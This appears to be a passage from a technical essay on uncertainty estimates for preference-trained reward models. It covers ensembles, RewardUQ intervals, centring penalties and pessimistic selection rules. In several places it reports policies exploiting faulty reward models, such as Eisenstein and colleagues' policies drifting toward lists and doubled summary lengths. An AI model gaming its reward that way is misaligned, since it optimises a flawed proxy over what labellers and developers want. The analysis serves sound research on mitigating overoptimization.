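The measure and the definition contradict each other about responses that labellers never see, but not about the prompt shift. For labels within a prompt, the shift is not epistemic under either the mutual-information measure or the narrow reducibility definition. Only the lack-of-knowledge definition might count it as epistemic.

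Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies a closer parallel. A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another gives the same output whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, so data can reveal only their product. Larger networks have many such redundancies. For instance, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. With unlimited data, a Bayesian can therefore know the function exactly while remaining uncertain about the weights.

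Rügamer tested this on small networks with up to 16,384 training examples. When the network had exactly as many neurons as the true function required, its predictions converged to that function, but the total variance of the weights across equivalent arrangements of the neurons stayed constant. Mutual information with the label can't reflect this variance. Rügamer still counts it as epistemic uncertainty and proposes measuring it by the variance of the weights. By analogy, variance in a reward that no comparison can remove would also count as epistemic uncertainty.

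Rügamer notes that analysing the function instead of its weights largely avoids the problem, except in procedures that use the weights directly. In one experiment, redundancy distorted estimates of how important each weight was, which made the network change too little when it learned a new task. Analysing the function isn't enough for a reward model, because a prompt shift, unlike a swap of neurons, changes the reward function itself. To remove the shift, a developer has to look at the gaps between rewards for responses to the same prompt.

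### Ignorance and imprecision

Statisticians who work with missing data distinguish imprecision, which comes from finite samples, from ignorance, which comes from incomplete observation (Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur, 2001, *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete contingency tables*). Kenward, Goetghebeur and Molenberghs (2001), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Incomplete Categorical Data*, observe that standard methods account for imprecision but that statisticians pay less attention to incompleteness.

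Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how they will vote, and 540 say yes, 360 say no and 100 refuse to answer. The share of yes votes in the sample is 54 per cent if everyone who refused votes no, and 64 per cent if they all vote yes. Molenberghs and colleagues call such a range of estimates a region of ignorance. Combining the confidence intervals for these estimates gives a region of uncertainty, which here runs from about 51 to 67 per cent. If the pollster asked 100,000 people and the proportions stayed the same, the region of uncertainty would shrink to between 53.7 and 64.3 per cent, but the region of ignorance would still be ten points wide.

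The region of ignorance is an estimate of what econometricians call the identified set. For A's reward, the region is the whole number line, however many comparisons labellers make. If the estimated gap between the rewards of A and C is 2, the region for that gap is the single number 2, so only imprecision is left.

The pollster could avoid reporting a range by assuming that those who refused would vote like everyone else, which gives a single estimate of 60 per cent with a narrow confidence interval. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that choosing an identifiable model in this way leaves only imprecision. Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2006), in *Ignorance and uncertainty regions as inferential tools in a sensitivity analysis*, observe that most standard estimates rely heavily on untestable assumptions when data are missing. Setting C's reward to zero has the same effect on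 the arithmetic. A's reward becomes 2, and its error bar shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

However, the people who refused to answer do have voting intentions, so the pollster's assumption is either right or wrong, whereas setting C's reward to zero may be only a choice of scale.

### Is there a true level to be ignorant of?

A person can lack knowledge only of something that could be known, and on one view there is nothing to know about the level of a reward. In the expected-utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, a utility function represents a person's preferences between lotteries, and adding a constant to it changes none of those preferences. The zero is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale. A developer who can't decide between rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would then be missing no fact, because both sets describe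 the same preferences. The lasting variance of 0.5 would come from treating the choice of zero point as an unknown quantity.

The analogy with utility supports this conclusion for only one constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes that a person has preferences among all the outcomes, so a single constant is free for the whole utility function. Comparisons within prompts leave a separate constant free for each prompt. Suppose a surveyor measures the heights of floors within each building in a street, but never between buildings. Adding 10 metres to every height only moves the zero point, but adding 10 metres in just one building can change which roof is the highest. There is a fact about which roof is the highest, even if the surveyor doesn't know it.

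It is less clear that responses to different prompts have a corresponding common measure. The stain responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the two responses about train times have rewards of 5 and 3. If a user asks both questions, giving C instead of A loses 2, and giving the better train answer instead of the worse one gains 2. The user gets one answer to each question either way, so whether this trade is worthwhile depends only on the gaps, provided they are on a common scale.

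The levels matter only when someone compares answers to different prompts. A labeller would have to say whether A is a better answer to the stain question than the train answer is to the train question. The labeller might prefer the train answer because it is better, or because a stained shirt is unpleasant. Anyone who believes in a true reward level needs to say whether it measures the quality of the answer or the pleasantness of the situation.

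On the opposing view, a reward represents how good a response is, and comparisons just don't reveal this. *RewardUQ* assumes this when it says that its intervals express uncertainty about "the true underlying reward". The strongest cases for this view involve prompts for which every response is bad. If all the responses to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, comparisons can show which is the least dangerous, but not that they are all unsafe. Yet it is plainly a fact that they are all unsafe, and a developer would want to know it.

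To connect this fact with the reward's level, the developer must say what a reward of zero means. Suppose the probability that a user finds a response acceptable is σ(r), so that a reward of zero means even odds. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then 88 per cent of users would accept A. If the rewards are −8, −9 and −10, about 3 in 10,000 would. Comparisons within the prompt can't distinguish these cases, so there is a real fact about users that the developer doesn't know. But if zero means the average reward of the three responses, A's reward is 1 in both cases, and the developer has nothing left to learn about its level.

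The two views are therefore compatible once we specify what a reward of zero means. Setting zero at the average reward of the three responses is a convention, but the reward at which half of users would accept a response is a fact about users. If zero is set by convention, or not set at all, it is a mistake to read an error bar on the reward as a measure of ignorance about a fact.

Whether the shift counts as epistemic uncertainty thus depends on what the developer wants to know. The shift doesn't affect whether labellers prefer A to B, or which of the three responses to show. If the developer wants to know whether any of them is acceptable, the shift is a missing piece of knowledge that more comparisons within the prompt can't supply. Data that tie rewards to an outside standard could supply it, which would make the uncertainty mechanism-reducible in Young's terms. "Residual ambiguity" is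 a safer name than "epistemic uncertainty" because it doesn't imply that more comparisons will help or that there is a true level.

The table compares four sources of uncertainty. "The same data" means more comparisons of pairs labellers have already compared, and "label predictions" means predictions of which response a labeller will prefer for a given prompt. The table's answers assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that each response has its own reward.

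| Source of uncertainty | Does more of the same data reduce it? | Do other data reduce it? | Does it affect label predictions? | Does it affect the choice within a prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller noise | No | Only if they explain the variation, for example by recording who the labeller was | Yes | No, once the gaps are known |
| Few comparisons | Yes | Yes, if they bear on the same gaps | Yes | Yes |
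| Responses never compared | No | Yes, comparisons that link them to the other responses | Yes, for pairs that include them | Yes, if they are among the options |
| Prompt shift | No | Yes, if the level has a factual meaning and the data bear on it | No | No |

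## How does the free shift distort ensembles and confidence intervals?

The prompt shift doesn't affect which response labellers prefer, but it can dominate the usual measures of a reward model's uncertainty, which attach an error bar to the reward of a single response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning, because training makes only the gaps between rewards predict preferences. An error bar around such a score may reflect uncertainty about labellers' choices, about where the zero lies, or both.

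### Splitting an ensemble's variance

Suppose a developer trains several reward models and scores the same responses to a prompt x with each. Let C(x) be the average reward that a member of the ensemble gives these responses, and let g(x, y) be the lead of response y over that average. Each member's reward is then r(x, y) = g(x, y) + C(x), so the variance across members is

Var(r(x, y)) = Var(g(x, y)) + Var(C(x)) + 2 Cov(g(x, y), C(x)).

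The first term measures disagreement about how y compares with the other responses, and the second measures disagreement about the prompt's level. The covariance can be positive or negative. The table shows the split for response A in three two-member ensembles, using the shirt responses A, B and C.

| The two members' rewards for A, B and C | Variance of A's lead | Variance of the level | Twice the covariance | Variance of A's reward | Variance of the gap between A and B |
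| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1) and (1, 2, 3) | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

In the top row, the members make the same prediction for every comparison, yet A's reward has a standard deviation of 7.07. The other two ensembles make identical predictions. In each, one member scores A above B and the other scores B above A by the same margin. But A's reward has a variance of 2 in one ensemble and 0 in the other, where the members' difference in level happens to cancel their difference in A's lead over B. A pointwise error bar can therefore be too small as well as too large.

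The split depends on the baseline we use to measure leads. If we measured them from response C instead of from the average, the three parts in the middle row would be 8, 2 and −8, which still add up to 2. The variance of the gap between A and B doesn't depend on the baseline, because each member's C(x) cancels from the gap, which removes both the variance of the level and the covariance.

### Medians, minimums and a penalty

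Eisenstein and colleagues recognised the problem for ensembles in 2023. If members have different values of C(x), they wrote, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". Suppose three members give responses A, B and C rewards of (0, 1, 2), (12, 11, 10) and (22, 21, 20). Two of the three prefer A, but the minimum rewards are 0, 1 and 2, which favour C, because they all come from the member with the lowest level. The median rewards, 12, 11 and 10, all come from the member with the middle level and would stay the same if the other two members reversed their preferences. The mean avoids this problem because averaging the levels adds the same amount to every response's reward.

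Their remedy was to penalise the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, with a weight of 0.01. (The printed formula adds the penalty to a likelihood that training maximises, so its sign should be negative.) They point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this correction because those labels already determine the reward's level.

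If the penalty worked perfectly, the two rewards in a training pair would be d/2 and −d/2, where d is the gap between them. The standard deviation of each reward would then be half that of the gap, and members that agreed on the gap would agree on both rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues used the penalty for all their reward models trained on comparisons and report no run without it, so their results don't show how much spread it removed.

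### Disagreement that a shift can't produce

Some of the spread in an ensemble comes from sources other than the shift. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet two models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of 16 responses only 39 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the task and model size. Models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning agreed 55 to 70 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would produce agreement about 6 per cent of the time.

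The paper's average scores suggest that near-ties among the responses explain only part of the models' disagreement. The largest reward models gave their own best of 16 summaries an average score of 2.45, and gave 2.02 to the summaries chosen by models from other pretraining runs. Both averages come from the same models and prompts, so the free shift cancels in the difference of 0.43. The models agreed on 40 per cent of the choices, where the difference is zero, so the average difference on the other 60 per cent must be about 0.7. A gap of that size is more than a near-tie, because under the Bradley-Terry model labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response 67 per cent of the time.

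Best-of-n selection also tends to promote responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree, as Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues noted in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of the same study.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured the variance of both single rewards and reward gaps across an ensemble. They trained one reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma-2B, a small open language model. They then froze the language model, attached nine more linear output layers, or heads, and trained the ten heads together. On four sets of test pairs, the variance of the ten rewards for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses was also "substantial", though it would have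 been zero if the heads had differed only by constants.

This rules out a pure shift, but it doesn't show how much of the variance in single rewards was real disagreement. If each of two rewards has a variance of 4, the variance of their gap can be anything from 0 to 16. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the spread reflects meaningful differences in learned preferences, but their description fits an ensemble whether shift makes up half the pointwise variance or none of it.

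There is good reason to expect some shift in an ensemble of linear heads. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, derive how a comparison changes a linear head. The reward is wᵀh(x, y), where w is the head's vector of weights and h(x, y) is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and response. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is

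−(1 − σ(d)) (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)).

The part that the two hidden states share cancels when their scores are subtracted. Each head starts with random weights, and training on the comparison doesn't change the score those weights give to the shared part.

A rough calculation shows that this leftover could be large. Hong and colleagues describe a common way to initialize a head, in which each weight is random with a variance of 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of entries in the hidden state. Gemma-2B's heads have 2,048 weights. In one of Hong and colleagues' models, the hidden states had a Euclidean length of about 92. If responses to a prompt shared a component of that length, the heads' initial levels would have a variance of 92²/2,049, or about 4. This is close to Banerjee and colleagues' figure, but the match may be a coincidence, because Gemma's hidden states may have a different length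 and its heads may have been initialized differently.

The random start may also cause some of the disagreement about gaps. Banerjee and colleagues trained the heads for 2,060 steps with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With their optimiser and schedule, each weight could typically move by only about 0.01. Its starting value would have a standard deviation of 0.022 under the scheme that Hong and colleagues describe. The heads would then still disagree about gaps largely because they had not trained for long. This disagreement does change predictions, but more training on the same comparisons could reduce it.

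Removing the shift doesn't make an ensemble's spread a complete measure of uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy on the rewards from an ensemble, and about half its answers ended up as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. When they trained a summarization policy the same way, its summaries roughly doubled in length. The ensemble members had all learned to overvalue the same features, so the variance of the reward gaps did not reveal the problem.

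### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compares four ways of attaching an interval to each reward. They differ in how they produce a spread of rewards and in what keeps each prompt's overall reward level from drifting.

| Method | Source of the spread | What restrains the level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks that read the output of one frozen language model | A centring penalty, for most base models |
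| Adapter ensemble | 8 adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's weights, each with its own linear head | A centring penalty |
| DPO with dropout | 20 random masks, each of which switches off part of the policy's last hidden state | The policy's probabilities must sum to one |
| Bayesian linear head | An approximate posterior over the weights of one linear head | The prior on the weights |

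The researchers chose settings on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training pairs, and also trained on two other datasets with about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions of Qwen 3 that other developers had fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million pairs. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered most. The head ensemble and the Bayesian head, which leave the language model frozen, improved the most from starting with an existing reward model.

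RewardUQ adds Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, weighted by γ, to the training loss for both ensembles. It calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, and warns that without the penalty, the freedom to add constants could produce "unintended large standard deviations" and poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates.

The appendix doesn't test this warning directly, since no reported experiment changes γ alone. For the head ensemble, the researchers searched over γ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, along with the learning rate and the weight λ of a second penalty, which keeps each head close to its random starting point. This second penalty preserves diversity among the heads, but it also preserves differences in their levels, because training on comparisons doesn't correct them. The search selected γ = 0 for three of the ten base models, and the selected λ was above zero in all three,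 so training preserved the differences in those heads' levels with no penalty to reduce them.

The calibration results don't show whether the shift distorts the confidence intervals. *RewardUQ* reports an expected calibration error below 0.10 across its settings. This error measures how far predicted preference probabilities are from observed frequencies, and the shift doesn't affect it because the predictions depend only on reward gaps. The project page also reports an expected bound calibration error below 0.04. This second measure counts only lower bounds above the observed frequency and upper bounds below it. An interval from 0 to 1 for every pair would score zero, so a low value doesn't show whether the intervals are too wide.

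RewardUQ's ranking score depends on interval width. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap, and the score adds credit for confident correct predictions and subtracts a penalty for confident wrong ones. For a given accuracy, if extra shift variance halved the share of confident predictions of both kinds, the score would fall by half. This somewhat favored a positive γ in the search when levels varied a lot. But the score doesn't separate intervals that are wide because of the shift from intervals that are wide because of uncertainty about which response is better.

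### Combining two pointwise intervals

To get an interval for a preference probability, RewardUQ combines the intervals for two rewards. Write r̄(y) and r̲(y) for the upper and lower bounds on the reward of y. Its bounds on the probability that labellers prefer y to y' are

upper: σ(r̄(y) − r̲(y')), lower: σ(r̲(y) − r̄(y')).

The upper bound thus pairs the highest plausible reward for y with the lowest plausible reward for y'.

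The developer in the earlier example has independent normal priors, has seen unlimited comparisons of A with B, and knows that the reward gap is exactly 1. The expected rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.707. With bounds one standard deviation either side, A's interval runs from −0.21 to 1.21 and B's from −1.21 to 0.21. The formula then gives a gap between −0.41 and 2.41, and hence a preference probability between 0.40 and 0.92, although the developer knows that the probability is 0.73.

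The formula's range is too wide because it combines a high reward for A with a low reward for B, which is impossible when the two rewards always rise and fall together. RewardUQ builds its bounds for the two ensembles and the dropout method from standard deviations, but it discards the correlations between responses.

| How the developer combines the two error bars | Interval for the gap | Interval for the probability |
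| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite extremes, two standard deviations | −1.83 to 3.83 | 0.14 to 0.98 |
| Opposite extremes, one standard deviation | −0.41 to 2.41 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| As if the errors were independent, one standard deviation | 0 to 2 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| With the actual correlation of 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.73 to 0.73 |

RewardUQ uses two standard deviations to set the interval width for the head ensemble and for DPO with dropout. At that width, the intervals for A and B would overlap unless the gap exceeded 2.83. Even with unlimited data, a prediction would count as confident in the ranking score only if labellers preferred one response more than 94 per cent of the time.

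Banerjee and colleagues make a different mistake in their theory, which models each estimated reward as the true reward plus normal noise that is independent across prompts and responses. A shared prompt shift violates this independence because it changes every reward for the prompt by the same amount.

RewardUQ's formula never understates the spread of the gap between two rewards. If the rewards have standard deviations u and u', the standard deviation of their gap d lies between |u − u'| and u + u', and the formula uses the upper end. That value is correct when the two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated, as they would be under perfect centring. The rewards in a centred pair are d/2 and −d/2, so u + u' equals the standard deviation of d. If the gap were known, the interval for such a pair would shrink to the single value 0.73. The formula's accuracy therefore depends on the centring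 penalty.

Someone who receives only the intervals can't correct them. *RewardUQ*'s software returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response. In the example, the standard deviation of the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 1.41 given those numbers. Calculating it requires the individual members' scores or the covariance between the two rewards.

A similar rule applies to leaderboards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate Bradley-Terry ratings for several groups of contestants, setting one rating in each group to zero, and warns that ratings from different groups can't simply be subtracted. Ensemble members are also fitted separately. If one member scores the shirt responses at 2, 1 and 0 and another scores them at 12, 11 and 10, the upper bound for A mostly reflects the higher-scoring member, and the lower bound for B mostly reflects the other.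 Bounds one standard deviation either side of each response's mean score then put the probability that A is preferred to B between about 0.000002 and 0.9999997, although both members predict 0.73.

### The Bayesian linear head

RewardUQ's Bayesian method has no ensemble, but it can have the same problem. The reward is r(x, y) = θᵀz, where z is the vector of features that a frozen language model computes for the prompt and response. The weights θ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. (This λ is the strength of the prior, not the penalty on the ensemble's heads.) After training, the method approximates the posterior by a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is H⁻¹, where

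H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all training pairs, I is the identity matrix, and w = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) is the information in a comparison whose predicted gap is d. The uncertainty of a single reward is u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

A feature with the same value in both responses of every pair adds nothing to the sum. Its row and column in H are zero except for λ on the diagonal, so its weight keeps the prior variance of 1/λ however many comparisons labellers make.

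The shirt responses have three features: the constant, the steps and the warning. With λ at 0.01, in the middle of the range that RewardUQ searched, 5,000 comparisons of A with B and 5,000 of B with C give H a diagonal of about 0.01, 983 and 983. The variance of A's reward is then 100 + 0.001 + 0.001, so its standard deviation is 10, while the standard deviation of the gap between A and B is only about 0.03. For this method, RewardUQ sets bounds half a standard deviation either side of each response's reward. These bounds put the probability that A is preferred to B between 0.0001 and 0.99998, although the comparisons determine it to within about a percentage point.

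The width of this interval comes from λ. With λ = 0.001, A's standard deviation would be 32, and with λ = 0.1 it would be 3.2, while the uncertainty about the gap would hardly change. RewardUQ also omits the weights w in practice, because recomputing them takes a lot of computation. Since w is at most 1/4, omitting it treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. This makes the estimated uncertainty about gaps too small but leaves the variance of 1/λ unchanged, so a larger share of the interval comes from the shared feature. The printed formulas also scale λ inconsistently. The fit averages the loss over the comparisons before adding the prior, while H sums over them, so with n comparisons the same λ is n times weaker in H than in the fit.

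In a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs, most real language-model features, unlike a constant, will differ at least slightly within some pairs. If a feature typically differed by 0.01 within a pair, then after 62,000 pairs the variance of its weight would be about 0.16 by RewardUQ's simplified calculation, compared with 100 if it never differed. The interval for a single reward can therefore depend heavily on tiny differences between the features of paired responses.

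A narrow interval can also be misleading. Suppose that every response to one prompt mentions hot water, while on other prompts some responses mention it and some don't. Labellers' comparisons on those other prompts determine the feature's weight, and the model adds that weight to every reward for the first prompt, with little uncertainty. But no comparison gives evidence about the first prompt's overall reward level. The level looks precise because the model assumes that a feature's effect within prompts also applies between them.

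### DPO's implicit reward

RewardUQ's remaining method trains a policy with DPO and, instead of a reward head, uses the policy's implicit reward, λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where λ is now the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The paper's definition also includes the prompt shift λ log Z(x), which would require summing over all possible responses. To measure uncertainty, the method applies random dropout masks to the policy and takes the standard deviation of the resulting rewards.

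If each mask could have its own arbitrary log Z(x), that standard deviation would be arbitrary too. But if we leave the term out, or use the same value for all masks, the level of the implicit reward is no longer free, because the probabilities π(y | x) must sum to one over all responses. Two masked policies that imply the same gap for every pair of responses are therefore the same policy and give every response the same implicit reward. In this respect, DPO avoids the defect of an uncentred ensemble.

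The standard deviation still doesn't measure uncertainty about a reward gap, because each implicit reward depends on the probabilities of all the other responses. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, with equal reference probabilities and λ = 1. Under one mask, the gaps between the implicit rewards of A, B and C are the same as those between 2, 1 and 0. Under another, the gap between A and B is unchanged but C is much better, so the gaps match those between 2, 1 and 4.

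| Rewards that match the mask's gaps | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Implicit reward of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.69 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 2, 1, 4 | −1.07 | −2.07 | 0.93 |

Both masks put A ahead of B by 1, but the implicit rewards of A and B each have a standard deviation of 1.25, because a better C takes probability away from both. RewardUQ's formula, which allows two standard deviations on each reward, would give the probability that labellers prefer A to B an interval from 0.02 to 0.998.

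Comparisons cover very few of the enormous number of responses a language model can write. DPO's loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same amount and other responses gain the lost probability. Masks that differ in how much probability they give those other responses will therefore also differ in the level of the pair. This difference has a definite meaning, since it reflects how much probability the policy gives the pair as a whole, but it may have nothing to do with which response is better.

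### Does centring carry over to new prompts?

The centring penalty acts on training pairs, but developers mostly use reward models on new prompts and on responses that a policy has just written. If a member's rewards are all too high by the same amount, the penalty removes that excess on all prompts, including new ones. An excess that varies from prompt to prompt is harder to correct. The penalty can train a network to keep its reward levels near zero on prompts like those in the training data, but on unfamiliar prompts the network has to extrapolate, and different members may extrapolate differently.

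Hong and colleagues come closest to testing this. They use a looser form of centring, which penalises the square of the average reward over a whole batch of training pairs. If one prompt's rewards are 10 too high and another's are 10 too low, the batch incurs no penalty. Because training draws batches at random, the penalty still discourages such differences on average, but more weakly, by a factor equal to the number of pairs in the batch.

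The reward models were trained on 51,200 pairs and tested on four kinds of data, combining familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. A larger reward model supplied the correct preferences. Reward models with the penalty predicted these preferences better than ordinary Bradley-Terry models, and the lengths of their hidden states varied less across the four kinds of data. But accuracy and rank correlation within a prompt don't depend on the prompt's level. The steadier lengths suggest steadier rewards but don't establish them, because a reward also depends on the direction of the hidden state. The experiment shows that a form of centring can improve predictions on new prompts, but not whether separately trained models agree on the level of those prompts.

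RewardUQ's tests on RewardBench leave the same question open, because they use pairs and none of its measures separates the level of the rewards from the gap between them. A developer could test this directly with an existing ensemble by scoring several responses to each of many new prompts with every member. For each prompt, the developer would then compute the variance across members of the average reward and of the gaps between responses. Comparing ensembles trained with and without the penalty would show how much shift variance the penalty removes on new prompts and whether it also changes the gaps.

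## When do distorted estimates lead to wrong decisions?

If a developer averages the scores of an ensemble whose members differ only in each prompt's reward level, best-of-n selection still picks the right response. Mistakes become possible when the decision also depends on the error bars. This happens most often with pessimism, which lowers a response's score in proportion to the uncertainty about its reward. The aim is to reduce what a policy gains from responses that a faulty reward model overrates. Developers also use error bars to decide which comparisons to pay for.

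### One gap, three conventions

Suppose a developer believes that the reward gap between B and A, r(x, B) − r(x, A), is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. B then has the higher reward with probability 69 per cent. The developer scores each response by its mean reward minus one standard deviation and selects the response with the higher score. This rule uses the reward of each response, not only the gap, so the developer has to choose a normalisation.

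| Normalisation | A: mean, standard deviation | A's score | B: mean, standard deviation | B's score | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's reward is 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 2 | −1 | A |
| B's reward is 0 | −1, 2 | −3 | 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| The two rewards sum to 0 | −0.5, 1 | −1.5 | 0.5, 1 | −0.5 | B |

Every row uses the same evidence about labellers' preferences. If A's reward is fixed at zero, all the uncertainty about the gap is in B's reward, so B receives the whole penalty; if B's reward is fixed at zero, A receives it. When the rewards must sum to zero, each response receives half the penalty, so the penalties cancel in the comparison and B scores higher because its mean reward is higher.

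Selecting A could be sensible if A were a trusted default and the developer wanted strong evidence before departing from it. But here the selection depends on a convention that the developer may not have adopted for that reason.

### The lowest score in the ensemble

Worst-case optimisation scores a response by the lowest reward that any ensemble member gives it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reason in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that a policy can't exploit an overestimate of a response's reward as long as at least one member doesn't make it.

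Suppose three members score (A, B) at (5, 4), (1, 2) and (3, 4). The lowest scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule selects B. Subtracting 10 from both of the first member's scores makes them −5 and −6. That member still scores A 1 point higher than B, so its predictions about labellers don't change. But the lowest scores are now −5 for A and −6 for B, so the rule selects A.

Fixing a normalisation makes the result reproducible, but the choice of normalisation still determines which response is selected. Taking the minimum across members selects A if every member gives A a reward of 0, and B if every member gives B a reward of 0. If each member's two rewards sum to zero, both responses have a minimum of −0.5 and the result is a tie. In all three cases, B's average reward exceeds A's by one third.

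### When the choice is safe

Taking the minimum score preserves any ranking that all the members agree on, whatever constants they add. If every member scores B above A, the member that gives B its lowest score gives A an even lower one, so A's minimum is below B's.

If the developer subtracts k standard deviations from each mean reward, no shift can change the choice once the mean gap between the two rewards exceeds k times the gap's standard deviation. This is because the standard deviations of the two rewards can differ by at most the standard deviation of their gap. With k = 1, the mean gap in the example would have to exceed 2.

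Variance penalties offer no such protection. The rule that Coste and colleagues call uncertainty-weighted optimisation scores a response by its average reward across ensemble members minus λ times the variance. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes several earlier studies that use the same kind of penalty. The penalties for B and A differ by 2λ times the covariance, across members, between the gap in their rewards and the mean of their two rewards. Unless the developer knows the gap exactly, a shift can make that covariance arbitrarily large.

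Such a penalty can lead to choosing A even when every ensemble member scores B higher. Suppose two members score (A, B) at (0, 1) and (0, 5), and λ = 0.5. A's penalized score is 0. B's mean is 3 and its variance is 4, so its penalized score is 1 and B is selected. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores changes them to (10, 15). A's mean is then 5 and its variance is 25, which gives −7.5. B's mean is 8 and its variance is 49, which gives −16.5. A is now selected, although both members still score B higher.

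*RewardUQ* cites several methods that discard samples with uncertain rewards during policy training. Such a filter can also go wrong if it uses a fixed limit on the variance of individual rewards. It may then discard every response to a prompt whose overall reward level is very uncertain, even if the developer knows all the differences in reward between those responses.

### One formula for the pessimistic rules

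Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single expression. They start with a probability distribution p(r | x, y) for the reward of each response and imagine an adversary who replaces it with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from p, which discourages extreme choices. The lowest achievable sum of expected reward and cost is the effective reward,

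r̃(x, y) = −β log E[exp(−r(x, y) / β)].

When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change the reward distribution, so the effective reward is close to the mean. As β falls to zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest reward in the distribution, which for an ensemble is the minimum over the members. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the penalty in policy training, for simplicity, so the developer has no separate λ to tune.

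To see what a prompt shift does, split the reward again into the response's lead g(x, y) and the prompt's level C(x). If C is independent of the leads, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, and

r̃(x, y) = −β log E[exp(−g(x, y) / β)] − β log E[exp(−C(x) / β)].

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't change the best policy. In the example where the rewards of A and B sum to zero, the effective rewards with β = 1 are −1 for A and 0 for B. An independent normal shift with a variance of 100 lowers both by 50, so B's effective reward is still 1 higher than A's.

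If C is correlated with the leads, the expectation doesn't factor. In the normal case the effective reward then contains the term −Cov(g(x, y), C(x)) / β, which can differ between responses. The normalisations in the table are extreme cases. If we start from rewards that sum to zero and set A's reward to zero, we add half the gap to both rewards, so the shift is perfectly correlated with the gap. The effective rewards of A and B become 0 and −1. Setting B's reward to zero instead makes them −3 and 0. With equal reference probabilities, the trained policy would give A a probability of 0.27 when the rewards sum to zero, 0.73 when A's reward is zero and 0.05 when B's is.

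Correlation can also arise from the prior, as in the earlier example of the standard refusal.

In a small ensemble, the members' levels and their gaps between B and A will be somewhat correlated by chance, even if the two are independent. Suppose there are five members, the expected gap is 1, and both the gap and the level have a standard deviation of 2 across members. With λ = 0.5, the chance covariance between gap and level typically moves B's score relative to A's by about 2, twice the expected gap. Hahami and colleagues warn that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

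A penalty on the standard deviation doesn't cancel an independent shift, even in an unlimited ensemble. Suppose the leads of two responses have standard deviations of 2 and 0, so the penalty is 2 larger for the first. An independent shift with a standard deviation of 10 raises the standard deviations to 10.2 and 10. The penalties then differ by only 0.2, which removes most of the intended caution about the first response.

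In their formula, Hahami and colleagues give each response its own distribution and don't model how rewards for the same prompt are correlated, so their adversary can assume a low level when judging B and a high one when judging A. They stress that the formula is only as informative as those distributions and that the variance must track true epistemic uncertainty, but they don't discuss the prompt shift. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

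The suggested λ = 1/(2β) can also turn a small distortion into a much larger change in score. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight β = 0.01, which would give λ = 50, but they used much smaller values of λ, such as 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 50, a covariance of only 0.01 between the gap and the level would change the relative score of two responses by 1.

### Caution inside policy training

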